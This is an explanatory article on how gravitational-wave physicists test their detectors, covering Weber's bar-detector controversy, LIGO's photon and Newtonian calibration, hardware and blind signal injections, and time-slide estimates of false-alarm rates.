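# Blind signal injection and independent detectors in gravitational-wave astronomy

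## What does a gravitational-wave detector measure, and why was it hard to believe one?

Gravitational-wave astronomy studies the universe through gravitational waves. Large masses produce these waves when they accelerate, and the waves travel at the speed of light, slightly changing the distances between objects. The main instruments are the two detectors of LIGO (the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory), at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, Virgo near Pisa in Italy, and KAGRA in Japan. The LIGO detectors recorded the first confirmed wave in September 2015. By May 2026, the total had reached 390, according to LIGO (2026).

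One way physicists have tested their own field is blind signal injection, in which a few people move a detector's mirrors to imitate a passing wave without telling the colleagues who analyse the data. Physicists also compare detectors that stand far apart, because a wave crosses all of them while most disturbances stay local. They do both because there is little reason to believe a single reading from an instrument this sensitive.

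### Strain and the interferometer

A gravitational wave lengthens distances in one direction while it shortens them at right angles, and half a cycle later it does the reverse. Physicists describe its size by the strain, h = ΔL/L, the change in a length divided by the length itself. The first detected wave had a peak strain of 1.0 × 10⁻²¹, as Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, reported. Each LIGO detector has two perpendicular arms 4 km long, so the difference between their lengths changed by

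ΔL = hL = 10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m,

which is about one four-hundredth of the diameter of a proton. The arms are long because ΔL grows with L. An instrument with one-metre arms would have to register a movement four thousand times smaller still.

The detector is an interferometer. A beam splitter sends laser light down both arms, mirrors return it, and the two beams recombine. If one arm grows relative to the other, the amount by which the returning light waves are out of step changes, and so does the brightness at the output. The mirrors at the two ends of each arm are the test masses, the objects whose separation the detector measures. Light bounces back and forth between them, which multiplies a gravitational wave's effect on the light by about 300. A laser input of 20 W builds up to 100 kW in each arm.

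Much of the remaining engineering keeps the test masses still. Each is a 40 kg block of fused silica at the bottom of a four-stage pendulum, which is supported by a platform that actively counters vibration. Above 10 Hz, these systems reduce the ground motion reaching the test masses by more than ten orders of magnitude. To convert the output light into strain, physicists push a test mass with a known force from an auxiliary laser, the photon calibrator, and measure how the output changes.

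### Picking a signal out of the noise

The detector outputs a continuous record of strain, nearly all of it noise. For sources whose waves theorists can calculate, such as two black holes spiralling together, the standard search method is matched filtering. A program slides a predicted waveform, called a template, along the data. At each moment it multiplies the two together and sums the products, giving more weight to frequencies where the detector has less noise. Dividing the sum by its typical size in noise alone gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). When the SNR in one detector exceeds a set threshold, the program stores the moment as a trigger.

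Since nobody knows a source's masses and spins in advance, the search needs many templates. *GW150914 Detection Case* (2015), an internal document of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration and Virgo Collaboration, gives the number for the first detection as 249,077. Two separate pipelines (programs that run the whole search, from data to ranked candidates) used this bank of templates. One pipeline, PyCBC, found an SNR of 19.7 at Hanford and 13.3 at Livingston. The combined SNR is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 24.

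Besides random noise, the detectors produce glitches, which are short bursts of noise from the machinery or its surroundings. An SNR of 24 is too high for random noise alone to explain, but a loud enough glitch can score highly against a template that it hardly resembles. The pipelines therefore also check whether the shape of the data matches the template. One test splits the template into frequency bands and checks whether each band contributed its expected share of the SNR. A well-matched signal should score around 1, and a badly matched glitch much higher. The 2015 event scored 1.05 at Hanford and 0.45 at Livingston.

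The searches then check for coincidence between detectors. A wave travelling at the speed of light takes at most 10 milliseconds to get from one LIGO site to the other, so the searches keep only triggers that fall within that time of each other, plus an allowance for timing error. Some accidental pairs still get through. Analysts estimate their number with time slides, in which they shift one detector's data in time so that any pairs they then find must be accidental.

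Physicists who doubt a gravitational-wave detection can't repeat the measurement or run the detector with the signal blocked, as a chemist could rerun a sample or run an instrument empty. Two black holes merge only once, and the detectors may have caught only a fraction of a second of it. No material blocks gravitational waves, so, as Abbott and colleagues point out, physicists can't record data that is certain to contain none. They have to work out how the instrument behaves without a signal from data that may contain signals.

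### Weber's coincidences

Most of these problems had already come up with the first gravitational-wave detectors, which Joseph Weber, an engineer at the University of Maryland, built in the 1960s. *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (Cervantes-Cota, Galindo-Uribarri and Smoot, 2016) describes the design as an aluminium cylinder, 153 cm long and 66 cm across, hanging from a steel wire in a vacuum chamber, with a belt of crystals that turned its vibrations into electrical signals. A passing wave would set the cylinder ringing. *The Search for Gravitational Waves* puts its sensitivity at a strain of about 10⁻¹⁶ for pulses lasting a millisecond, which is a hundred thousand times larger than the peak strain of the wave LIGO eventually detected.

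Weber saw early on that he needed coincident signals, so he put a second bar at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 km away, and discarded anything that only one bar registered. In 1969 he published a list of 17 coincident events. He wrote in the abstract, reprinted in *Long Journey toward the Detection of Gravitational Waves* (2018), that the chance that all of them were accidents was "incredibly small". A year later he reported that many of the signals seemed to come from the centre of the galaxy. By 1973 the claimed excess had grown to about seven events a day, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010).

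Weber's detection rate implied that the galaxy was turning about 1,000 solar masses a year into gravitational waves, but the theorists Sciama, Field and Rees calculated that it could lose no more than 200 a year without visibly breaking apart. Weber's signals also peaked once every 24 hours, when the galactic centre was in the right part of the sky, but they should have peaked every 12 hours. The Earth is transparent to gravitational waves, so the bars should have responded just as well when the galactic centre was beneath them. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, notes that the 24-hour pattern later disappeared.

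About ten groups tried to repeat the result, and none could. Critics also found a programming error in Weber's analysis that had generated false coincidences, and he admitted it. Worse, he had reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings were four hours apart. The usual explanation is a mix-up between Greenwich time and US eastern daylight time, which differ by four hours. A gravitational wave would not take four hours to cross the United States, so something else must have produced that excess.

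Weber's excess of coincidences could plausibly have come from the way he chose his trigger threshold. An experimenter who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that yields the most coincidences will tend to find an excess even in pure noise. Garwin and Levine produced a false signal this way in a 1974 computer simulation, and Peter Kafka of the Max Planck Institute in Munich did it with real data. Weber denied having tuned anything. In 1976 his group published an excess that persisted across a range of thresholds, at between 2 and somewhat over 4 standard deviations, and in 1977 he added that he had withdrawn from the data reduction in 1972. By then hardly anyone was paying attention, and Franklin found no published attempt to answer the 1976 defence.

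### Can calibration settle such a dispute?

The argument about planted signals has outlasted the bar detectors. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and recovered them. Weber's preferred nonlinear analysis algorithm did not recover such pulses, whether he or his critics applied it. The critics concluded that his set-up was less sensitive than theirs. Weber argued instead that because his algorithm did worse on short test pulses but found more events, the real waves must be longer than the test pulses. He also suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in the bar and so produce a larger response than anyone had calculated.

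Ronald Drever's group tested some of this by injecting pulses too weak to detect, to see whether stored energy would amplify them. None became visible in two months. The group then injected trains of five equal pulses, reasoning that if the first drained the stored energy, it should come out largest. They saw no significant difference between the pulses. Drever also looked for longer waves but found none.

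Harry Collins, a sociologist who interviewed the physicists during the dispute, thought that no such test could have been decisive. One needs a good detector to find out whether gravitational waves of detectable size reach the Earth, but one can only tell that a detector is good by seeing it give the right result, which depends on whether the waves are there. Collins named this circle the experimenters' regress in his book *Changing Order* (1985). Calibration can break the circle only if one assumes that the planted signal acts on the instrument as the unknown one would. According to Feiten's summary of the book, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, one physicist challenged that assumption because an electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. Collins argues that Weber hurt his case by accepting electrostatic pulses as a fair test when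 he could have refused.

On this account, people ended the dispute, and they relied on more than measurements. Collins's interviewees told him that they had judged the rival experiments partly by the experimenters' reputations, institutions and even nationality. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2016), Collins credits the outcome partly to certain scientists' determined efforts to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

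Franklin, a physicist and philosopher at the University of Colorado, replies that the critics had better evidence. The critics exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They also ran Weber's own algorithm on their data and still saw nothing. Franklin argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the bars were an unusual case for calibration. In most experiments the test signal clearly represents the real one well enough, and where this isn't clear, physicists put considerable effort into establishing it. Feiten adds that scientists may well rely on reputation even when better criteria exist, so their doing so here does not prove that there were none.

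Collins seems right that recovering a planted pulse shows only that the detector and the analysis respond to pulses of that kind. Concluding that they would also detect real waves takes a separate argument. The case against Weber did not depend on that argument, because an excess of coincidences between recordings made four hours apart counts against his method whatever shape gravitational waves have. That excess alone might have been a fluke, but together with the programming error and the failed replications, it left little support for his claims.

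The circle also became less of a problem over time, because physicists learned what to expect without using a gravitational-wave detector. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of stars, one of them a pulsar, whose orbit turned out to be losing energy as general relativity predicts for a system that emits gravitational waves. Later, physicists used computers to solve Einstein's equations and obtain the detailed waveform of a black-hole merger. Physicists were still hard to convince. Collins counts about half a dozen more claims between Weber's and 2015, all from detectors more sensitive than Weber's, and all rejected after fierce argument.

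### GW150914 and the observing runs

The claim that lasted is GW150914, a signal named after its date. It reached Livingston on 14 September 2015 at 09:50:45 UTC and Hanford 6.9 milliseconds later. An automatic search that assumes no particular waveform flagged it within three minutes. The matched-filter searches came afterwards, so the discovery did not depend on looking for a waveform that theorists had predicted.

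Over 0.2 seconds the signal rose from 35 to 150 Hz in about eight cycles, and from this alone one can get most of the way to the source. For two orbiting bodies of masses m₁ and m₂, the frequency f and its rate of increase ḟ fix a combination of the masses called the chirp mass:

ℳ = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5) = (c³/G) × [(5/96) π^(−8/3) f^(−11/3) ḟ]^(3/5)

Here c is the speed of light and G the gravitational constant. The data give about 30 solar masses, which requires a total of at least 70 or so. The wave has twice the frequency of the orbit, so at 150 Hz the bodies were circling each other 75 times a second, and two equal masses of that total would then be only about 350 km apart. Neutron stars are small enough but too light. A black hole with a neutron star would need so large a total mass that the pair would have merged at a much lower frequency. That leaves two black holes. The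 full analysis put them at 36 and 29 solar masses, merging into one of 62, with about three solar masses radiated away as gravitational waves. (The simple estimate comes out slightly higher because the expansion of the universe stretches the signal.)

The detectors have worked in long observing runs with upgrades in between.

| Run | Dates | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial detectors | 2002–2011 | Joint runs of LIGO, Virgo and smaller detectors; upper limits only |
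| O1 | September 2015 – January 2016 | LIGO alone; GW150914 |
| O2 | November 2016 – August 2017 | Virgo joined for the last month |
| O3 | April 2019 – March 2020 | Ended a month early because of Covid-19 |
| O4 | May 2023 – November 2025 | A merger every two or three days |

The 390 published signals run up to January 2025, when the second part of O4 ended. According to the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics' *Astronomy with gravitational waves*, the third part yielded another 68 candidates, which the collaborations are still examining. As of late 2026, the detectors are between runs. In April, LIGO's *Observing Run Plans* (2026) scheduled a six-month run, IR1, for autumn 2026, but the target is now mid-January 2027.

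### What a claimed signal has to survive

Anyone who announces a gravitational wave can expect some version of the following doubts.

- The detector may not respond to a wave in the way its calibration implies.
- Unrelated noise in two detectors may have lined up by chance.
- Something on Earth, a lightning strike for instance, may have disturbed both sites.
- The analysts may be unable to tell a real signal from a false one, or may miss real ones.
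- Somebody may have planted the signal, or a software fault may have done so.
- The noise at the two sites may be correlated, in which case coincidence is worth less than it appears.
- Detectors with similar designs and shared software may share their mistakes.
- Outsiders who start from the same data may not find the event.
- The candidate may be too weak to call either way.
- No other kind of telescope may have seen anything.

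## How do known forces show that the detector responds correctly?

The first of these doubts is that the detector's output may imply a different distance from the one a mirror actually moved. LIGO's physicists check this with the photon calibrator, which moves a mirror by a distance they can calculate without the detector. They then compare that distance with the one the output implies.

### From laser power to displacement

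Light carries momentum, so it pushes on a mirror that reflects it. A beam of power P delivers momentum at the rate P/c, and reflection reverses the part perpendicular to the surface. A beam arriving at an angle θ therefore exerts a force F = 2P cos(θ)/c. The test mass hangs from a pendulum that swings about once a second, and at much higher frequencies it responds almost as if it were floating free. If the power rises and falls at frequency f, Newton's second law then gives the size of the movement:

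x = F / (M(2πf)²) = 2P cos(θ) / (M c (2πf)²)

In LIGO's photon calibrators, which Karki, Tuyenbayev and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Advanced LIGO Photon Calibrators*, θ is 8.75° and the mirror's mass M is 40 kg. Suppose the power varies by 10 mW at 100 Hz. The force is 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹ N, roughly the weight of a seven-nanogram speck of dust, and

x = (2 × 0.010 × 0.988) / (40 × 3.0 × 10⁸ × 628²) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m.

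Over a 4 km arm, that displacement is a strain of about 10⁻²¹, the same as the peak strain of GW150914. No quantity in the formula depends on the interferometer or on gravitational waves. Physicists can get them all from scales, the engineering drawings, a clock and a power meter.

Calibrating the power meter is the hard part. Once a year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calibrated a light sensor that LIGO calls its gold standard. LIGO's staff used it to calibrate a working standard for each observatory, then used the working standards to calibrate the sensors at the ends of the arms. To compare the gold standard with a working standard, they split a laser beam in two, put one sensor in each beam, recorded both at once, and then swapped the sensors and recorded again. Fluctuations in the laser and any unevenness in the beam splitter cancel out when these readings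 are combined into a ratio of the two sensors' responses.

At the end of each arm, one sensor measures the light going in and another measures the light coming back. About 1.5% of the light is lost between them, and the staff can rarely open the vacuum system to find out where. They take the midpoint of the two readings as the power at the mirror and widen the uncertainty to allow for the loss.

The position of the light on the mirror also matters. In 2009 physicists showed that a calibration beam could cause errors as large as 50% by slightly denting the surface that the main laser was measuring. The present design splits the light into two equal beams, which strike the mirror about 11 cm above and below its centre. If these beams are unequal or badly placed, the mirror rotates slightly, and if the main beam is also off-centre, the rotation appears as a change in length.

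### From raw output to strain

The interferometer works only while the laser light resonates in its arms, so a control system pushes on a test mass to cancel changes in the difference between the arm lengths. At frequencies up to about 300 Hz, it cancels the changes caused by gravitational waves along with all the others. The output light registers only the remaining movement, so physicists have to calculate how far the mirrors would have moved without the control system.

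Wade, Betzwieser and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Low-Latency, High-Fidelity Calibration of the LIGO Detectors with Enhanced Monitoring Tools*, set out the calculation. Let ΔL be the change that would have occurred without the control system, and d the raw output. Three functions of frequency connect them:

- C, the sensing function, is the output per unit of actual movement.
- D is a set of digital filters that turns the output into a control signal.
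- A, the actuation function, is the movement that the control signal produces.

The control system subtracts a movement ADd, so the output is d = C(ΔL − ADd). Solving for ΔL and dividing by the arm length L gives the strain:

h = ΔL/L = R d/L, where R = (1 + ADC)/C

R is the detector's response function. Physicists know D exactly, because it is software that they wrote. But C and A describe hardware, and both change over time. Mirrors go out of alignment within seconds, stray electric charge builds up over days, and in the O4 run the mirrors took one and a half to two hours to settle after the laser reached full power, because they bend as they warm. Physicists can't switch off the control system to measure C by itself, because the interferometer doesn't work without that system. Applying a known force from outside avoids this problem, because the force enters the loop where a gravitational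 wave would.

During breaks in observing, the physicists step the photon calibrator through about 60 frequencies, which takes around an hour, and build a model of R from the results. During observing, they leave a few steady tones running, which software later subtracts from the data. The known strain of a tone divided by the strain reconstructed at the same frequency should equal 1. In September 2015, a tone near 332 Hz revealed drifts of up to 3% over eight days, which the analysts could then correct. Since the start of O4, a monitoring program has displayed these ratios in real time.

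Karki and colleagues also report a test of whether the detector ignores changes that affect both arms equally. At Livingston, physicists used two photon calibrators to lengthen and shorten both arms together by the same amount, and less than 0.2% of the movement showed up as a difference between them. Another test measured the delay between a push and the output as 109.2 ± 2.2 microseconds. This agrees with the sum of the known delays: 76 microseconds for digital data acquisition, 20 for the analogue electronics and 13 for light to travel along the arm.

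### How accurate are the push and the strain?

The accuracy of the push has improved steadily. In 2016 Karki and colleagues put the uncertainty in the mirror's displacement at 0.75%, mostly from laser power (0.57%) and rotation of the mirror (0.40%). Those components combine to about 0.70%, though, and Wade and colleagues give 0.72% for the same period. The uncertainty fell to 0.42% in O3 and 0.3% in O4. At Livingston it reached 0.15%, because better mirror coatings let the main beam sit near the centre.

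The strain is less accurate, because the model of R adds errors of its own. For GW150914, physicists needed months of work to get the error below 10% in size and 10 degrees in phase. Wade and colleagues describe the O4 data as accurate to the same level but ready within seconds. Typical errors are smaller. *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts* (2025) gives about 2% at most frequencies for much of O4's first part, rising to 5% at 4,000 Hz at Hanford. *Updated Upper Limits on the Isotropic Gravitational-Wave Background* (2026) combines the maximum uncertainties of the two LIGO detectors and gets 6.2% for O4's second part and 13.4% for the start of its third, when Hanford's uncertainty was unusually large.

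Errors of this size hardly affect whether a search finds a signal. The loss of sensitivity grows with the square of the calibration error, so a 10% error causes a loss on the order of 1%. Errors in the estimates of the source's properties grow in direct proportion to the calibration error. For example, a strain reading that is 5% too high makes a merger look about 5% closer than it is.

A small stated uncertainty can still be wrong, and comparing references gives the best evidence of such errors. *The Advanced Virgo Photon Calibrators* (Estevez, Lagabbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that Virgo's physicists found and removed a bias of 3.92% when they checked their photon calibrators against LIGO's gold standard. Sharing a standard removes disagreements between observatories, but an error in that standard would affect all of them. Such an error was a real possibility, because comparisons of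 different countries' laser-power standards showed an uncertainty of a few percent, according to *Improving the absolute accuracy of the gravitational wave detectors* (2018).

For O4, the observatories therefore sent two sensors back and forth between NIST and its German counterpart, the PTB. *Improved accuracy of the reference photon calibration standards* (Bhattacharjee, Grimaud and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two institutes agreed to within about 0.2% over almost three years. When the observatories compared the travelling sensors with their own, the results varied by about 0.1% for LIGO and 0.2% for Virgo. These variations are small, but much larger than the measurement uncertainties could explain, so some source of error remains unidentified. To save resources, the collaborations plan to use only one of the institutes in the next run.

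Both institutes measure the power of light, so they would not catch a mistake in how that power turns into a push. A Newtonian calibrator avoids this problem by using gravity from a rotor with heavy cylinders spaced unevenly around it. As the rotor spins near a mirror, its gravitational pull on the mirror varies by an amount that physicists can calculate from masses and distances. Jones, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Calibrators*, compared the two methods using measurements made at Hanford in September 2020. The rotor pulled on the mirror in one arm while a photon calibrator pushed on the mirror in the other, at frequencies 0.1 Hz apart, and the experimenters later swapped the frequencies. The ratio of measured to expected strain was consistently 0.5–1% higher for the photon calibrator. The gap is mostly within the uncertainties, but its cause is unknown, and the photon calibrators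 have changed since.

Virgo now uses gravity as its primary calibration force. Its reference in O4 was a Newtonian calibrator with a systematic uncertainty of about 0.12%, according to *Calibration of the AdvancedVirgo+ Gravitational Wave Detector* (2026). Just before the run, Virgo's physicists adjusted their photon calibrators to match it. LIGO still relies on light, so comparing the observatories now also means comparing two kinds of force.

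### Injecting a whole waveform

The same equipment can move a mirror in the pattern of a gravitational wave. Physicists call this a hardware injection, and it tests everything from the mirror to the search programs. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes the injections in LIGO's first observing run, O1. The operators need to push only one mirror, because another control system, which holds the average arm length constant, moves the other arm the opposite way.

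The team began with the electrostatic drive, a set of electrodes a few millimetres behind the test mass. But the detector also uses these electrodes to hold its arms in place, which takes up much of their range. In December 2015 the team switched to the photon calibrators, which could make larger movements. The movement a given force produces falls with the square of the frequency, so the photon calibrators are too weak to reproduce the highest frequencies of the signal from two neutron stars merging 100 megaparsecs (about 330 million light-years) away.

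After detecting GW150914, the team injected ten signals resembling it. They did the same after GW151226, a weaker merger detected in December 2015. The PyCBC search recovered 19 of the 20 injections. For 17 of them, it estimated that noise alone would produce a candidate that strong less than once a century, and for the other two, between once a decade and once a century. The search missed the remaining injection because its SNR at Livingston was below the threshold of 5.5. The expected SNR was about 6, and ordinary noise can easily cause a difference of that size. Another injection had SNRs of 16.1 and 10.9 in the two detectors, instead of the expected 22.1 and 13.4, because a loud glitch at Livingston closely followed it.

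A search that assumes no particular waveform recovered 28 of 34 injections resembling GW150914. A second program then reconstructed those 28 waveforms with an average match of 94% to the injected signals. Searches of this kind had missed the real GW151226, and they found only one of ten injections resembling it. This low recovery rate is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the injections were about as hard to find as the real event.

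The team also simulated a gravitational-wave background, the combined signal of many sources too faint to detect individually. Physicists express its strength as a fraction of the energy density that would make the universe spatially flat. The team injected a background of 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ for ten minutes, and the analysis recovered (8.8 ± 0.6) × 10⁻⁵. The team also injected short, very loud bursts, which showed that some auxiliary sensors respond to mirror motion. Those sensors can't safely be used to reject candidates.

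Hardware injections disturb the detector, so there can't be many of them. When analysts need large numbers of injections, they use software injections, which they add to the recorded data without moving anything in the detector. Hardware and software injections with the same waveforms gave similar results, which justifies using software injections to estimate how often a search misses real signals.

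### Simulated pulsars

Some injections run for as long as the detectors do. They simulate the faint gravitational wave, almost constant in frequency, that a spinning neutron star should emit if it isn't perfectly symmetrical. Nobody has detected such a wave yet, and doing so may take months or years of data. The analysis must track the wave's phase throughout, for up to 100 billion cycles, so a small timing fault that would hardly affect the detection of a merger could ruin the search.

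In O1 the team simulated 15 of these stars and recovered all but the lowest in frequency, where the noise was too strong. The recovered waves lagged behind the intended ones by a phase proportional to frequency, as a constant time delay would cause. The delay was about 150 microseconds, and the team traced it to the injection system. The injections also confirmed that the two detectors' outputs had the correct sign. If one had the wrong sign, a passing wave would appear upside down in its data, and astronomers could look for the source in the wrong part of the sky.

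For O4 the number of simulated pulsars rose to 18, two of them orbiting a companion. Baxi, Leviton and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers*, analysed the first part of the run, from May 2023 to January 2024. Six of the signals are strong enough to show up in a single day's data. Software checks these six daily for sudden changes, such as a sign flip or an extra delay in the digital electronics, which matters most after the weekly Tuesday maintenance. The others take longer to detect. One had a strain amplitude of 8 × 10⁻²⁶, about 12,000 times smaller than the peak of GW150914, and its recovered amplitude agreed with the intended one only by September at Hanford and October at Livingston.

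On average, the recovered amplitudes were too low by 0.83 ± 0.25% at Hanford and 1.12 ± 0.23% at Livingston. These shortfalls are three to five times the statistical error, so they are probably real, but they are small enough that the injection system may have pushed about 1% too weakly. The timing was off by about 3 microseconds at Hanford and 6 at Livingston, both well under the 61-microsecond cycle of the detectors' control system. Baxi and colleagues also used the simulated stars to test a procedure that cuts loud glitches out of the data, and found that it reduced the noise without noticeably changing the recovered signals.

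### What a successful recovery leaves open

Injection and calibration share a reference, the gold standard. If it were wrong by 1%, every injected signal would be 1% too strong or too weak, but the calibrated strain would be wrong by the same factor in the opposite direction, so the recovered amplitude would still match the intended one. Only a comparison with an independent force would reveal such an error, which makes the unexplained discrepancy between the light-based and gravity-based calibrations at Hanford more interesting than its size suggests.

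Collins asks whether a planted signal acts on the instrument as a real one would. LIGO is better placed to answer this than Weber's critics were with their electrostatic pulses, because an interferometer measures the separation of mirrors that are nearly free to move, and according to general relativity a wave changes that separation. Biwer and colleagues acknowledge that pushing a mirror isn't quite equivalent to a passing wave, but the difference is well understood and matters only at high frequencies. The argument still relies on general relativity for the effect of a wave on the mirrors, which pushing a mirror cannot test.

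The waveforms of the injected mergers and the templates that searches use to find them are calculated from general relativity. If real black holes merged differently, both would be wrong but would still match each other. Searches that don't assume a particular waveform reduce this worry for strong signals like GW150914, but much less for weak ones like GW151226.

Finally, everyone involved knows when these injections happen and what they should look like. The injections can test the equipment and the programs, but they reveal little about how people would judge an unexpected candidate, which is one reason LIGO and Virgo have also injected signals in secret. Recovering every injection would also not show how often noise in two detectors coincides by chance and produces an equally convincing candidate.

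## Could two detectors fire together by chance?

Noise often produces triggers in two detectors at nearly the same moment. Before physicists can take a coincidence seriously, they have to work out how often noise alone would produce one at least as strong.

### How many accidental pairs to expect

Suppose two detectors run for a time T and record λ₁ and λ₂ triggers, all of them noise and all at random moments. Analysts count two triggers as coincident if they are no more than δt apart. Each trigger in the first detector therefore has a window of length 2δt around it, and any given trigger in the second has a chance of 2δt/T of landing in that window. There are λ₁λ₂ possible pairs, so the expected number of accidental coincidences is

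n = 2 λ₁ λ₂ δt / T

Capano, Dent and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance*, simulated runs of 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, with around 10,000 triggers per detector and δt set to 50 milliseconds. This gives

n = 2 × 10,000 × 10,000 × 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 10.

Ten coincidences in 12 days would therefore not be evidence of gravitational waves. In real searches, analysts reduce the number by also requiring both triggers to come from matching templates, but some accidental pairs always remain. Most are weak, because weak triggers far outnumber strong ones. To judge a strong candidate, analysts need to know how often noise produces strong pairs, and they can't calculate this from theory because nobody has a reliable model of glitches.

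### Time slides

They measure it instead, with time slides. The procedure is simple:

1. List the triggers from each detector, with their times and strengths.
2. Shift all the times in one list by the same amount. The shift has to be longer than a wave's travel time between the detectors, plus timing error, so that the two triggers from a real wave no longer line up.
3. Count the coincidences that now appear, and note how strong each one is.
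4. Go back to the original lists and repeat with a different shift.

Each slide imitates another run of the same length with the same kind of noise. A hundred slides of a 12-day run give 1,200 days of accidental coincidences. The false-alarm rate of a candidate is the number of slid pairs at least as strong as it, divided by the total time in all the slides. If no pair is that strong, analysts can only say that the rate is below one per total slid time.

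PyCBC lowers the SNR of any trigger whose shape fits its template badly, then ranks pairs of triggers by their combined SNR (*The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence*, 2015).

A false-alarm rate becomes a probability once one knows how long the search lasted. If noise produces such events independently at a steady rate, the chance of getting none in a given time is exp(−rate × time). The chance of at least one is therefore

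false-alarm probability = 1 − exp(−rate × time).

For rare events this is almost the same as the rate multiplied by the time.

Analysts also correct for the number of categories a search uses. Long and short templates pick up different kinds of glitch, so a search usually sorts its candidates into categories and compares each one with noise from its own category. Each added category gives noise another chance to produce a convincing candidate. If noise produces such a candidate once a century in each of six categories, the whole search will produce about six a century. Analysts therefore multiply the false-alarm rate by the number of categories, which is called the trials factor.

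### The candidate of September 2010

On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors registered what looked like a merger, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 at Hanford and 10 at Livingston. A few colleagues had secretly planted the signal, but the analysts calculated its significance without knowing this. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) describe the calculation in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*.

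The two SNRs combine to 18, but the signal fitted the templates imperfectly, which lowered its ranking to 12.5. The analysts began with 100 slides, none of which produced a Hanford–Livingston pair that strong in the same mass range. Because 100 slides of a short run cover little time, they could conclude only that the false-alarm rate was below 1 in 23 years. A rate of 1 in 23 years would be far too high for a first detection.

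They then took four months of data around the candidate and made every possible slide in steps of 5 seconds, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years. Five pairs were at least as strong as the candidate, so the rate was 5 in 200,000 years, or 1 in 40,000. The search had three mass ranges and, at that time, two types of coincidence: Hanford with Livingston, and all three detectors together. That made a trials factor of 6, and 40,000 divided by 6 is about 7,000 years. The search covered 0.47 years of data, so the false-alarm probability was

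1 − exp(−0.47/7,000) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵.

For comparison, after the analysts removed the planted signal, the strongest remaining event had a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per year. Noise has a roughly 40% chance of producing an event that strong in about half a year of data.

Each of the five stronger pairs consisted of the candidate's own Hanford trigger and an unrelated burst of noise at Livingston. When the analysts left out 8 seconds of data around the candidate and repeated the slides, no pair was as strong as the candidate. The rate would then have been below 1 in 200,000 years before the trials factor, and below about 1 in 33,000 years after it. The candidate's significance changed by at least a factor of five depending on whether its own triggers counted as noise.

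### Should a candidate's own triggers count as noise?

The argument for removing a candidate's triggers from the time slides is that a real signal would contaminate them. If a gravitational wave caused the Hanford trigger, pairing it with Livingston noise doesn't show how often noise alone produces coincidences. Including such pairs overstates that rate, which may lead physicists to dismiss real signals.

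The argument for keeping them is that a false-alarm probability is the chance of getting such a strong candidate if everything in the data is noise. On that assumption, the Hanford trigger was a glitch, and it is the best available evidence that Hanford produces glitches that loud. An analyst who deletes it is already assuming part of what the analysis is supposed to test.

Capano and colleagues tested both policies on simulated triggers. The organisers defined the noise in each detector with formulas, so they could calculate the true false-alarm probability of any candidate. They hid the formulas from three teams, who had to estimate the probabilities from the triggers alone. Each team ran its own algorithm twice, once keeping all the triggers and once removing those that formed coincidences. Each of the 14 experiments had a different mixture of noise and signals and consisted of 100,000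 simulated observing runs. Four experiments contained no signals, and the others contained up to about three detectable signals per run.

The three algorithms mostly agreed. The two policies, keeping all triggers or removing coincident ones, gave similar answers for ordinary candidates but not for rare ones. In runs of pure noise, an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000 or less should occur once in 10,000 runs. It occurred at that rate when all triggers were kept. When coincident triggers were removed, it occurred about three times as often in three of the noise-only experiments and about seven times as often in the fourth, which used noise modelled on real LIGO data.

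Sometimes the loudest glitch in one detector lines up by chance with a trigger in the other, and the pair becomes the strongest candidate of the run. Removing the glitch from the time slides then removes the only trigger that could have produced other pairs as strong, so the candidate looks almost impossible to explain as noise. In these simulations, a given trigger had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental partner, and the two policies began to disagree at about that probability.

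In most of the experiments, removal was still correct on average. But a probability can't be less than zero, so a few estimates that were much too high balanced many that were too low. For candidates with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the typical estimate after removal was 10 to 100 times too small, except in experiments with many signals. Keeping all the triggers made the average estimate in the same range up to about ten times too high. Physicists deciding whether to announce a discovery have only one run, so a method that is correct on average over 100,000 runs is of little help to them.

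Keeping everything also separated signals from noise slightly better in some of the experiments where signals were rare. In one, it found about 10% more signals for the same number of false alarms. When signals were common, the two policies did equally well. Neither policy handled a signal that was extremely loud in one detector and too weak to register in the other. Such a signal forms no coincidence, so the removal policy leaves it in, and it inflates the noise estimate under both policies.

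Capano and colleagues recommended keeping all the triggers for a first detection and accepting that the estimate would probably be conservative. This seems right, because until someone has detected a gravitational wave, there is a serious possibility that everything is noise, and the test should allow for it. Once physicists have accepted an event as real, they have no reason to keep treating it as noise when they assess the next candidate.

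### How GW150914 passed five sigma

Analysts kept GW150914's triggers in the background estimate when they calculated the event's significance, then removed them when they assessed the next candidate (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016, *GW150914*).

After discarding bad stretches, the analysts had 16 days of data from times when both detectors were running. PyCBC shifted one detector's triggers by multiples of 0.1 seconds more than ten million times, which gave the equivalent of 608,000 years of data. The analysts checked that such small steps gave independent results by comparing the number of coincidences in successive shifts. If the results were independent, the variance of the differences should have been 2, and it was 1.996.

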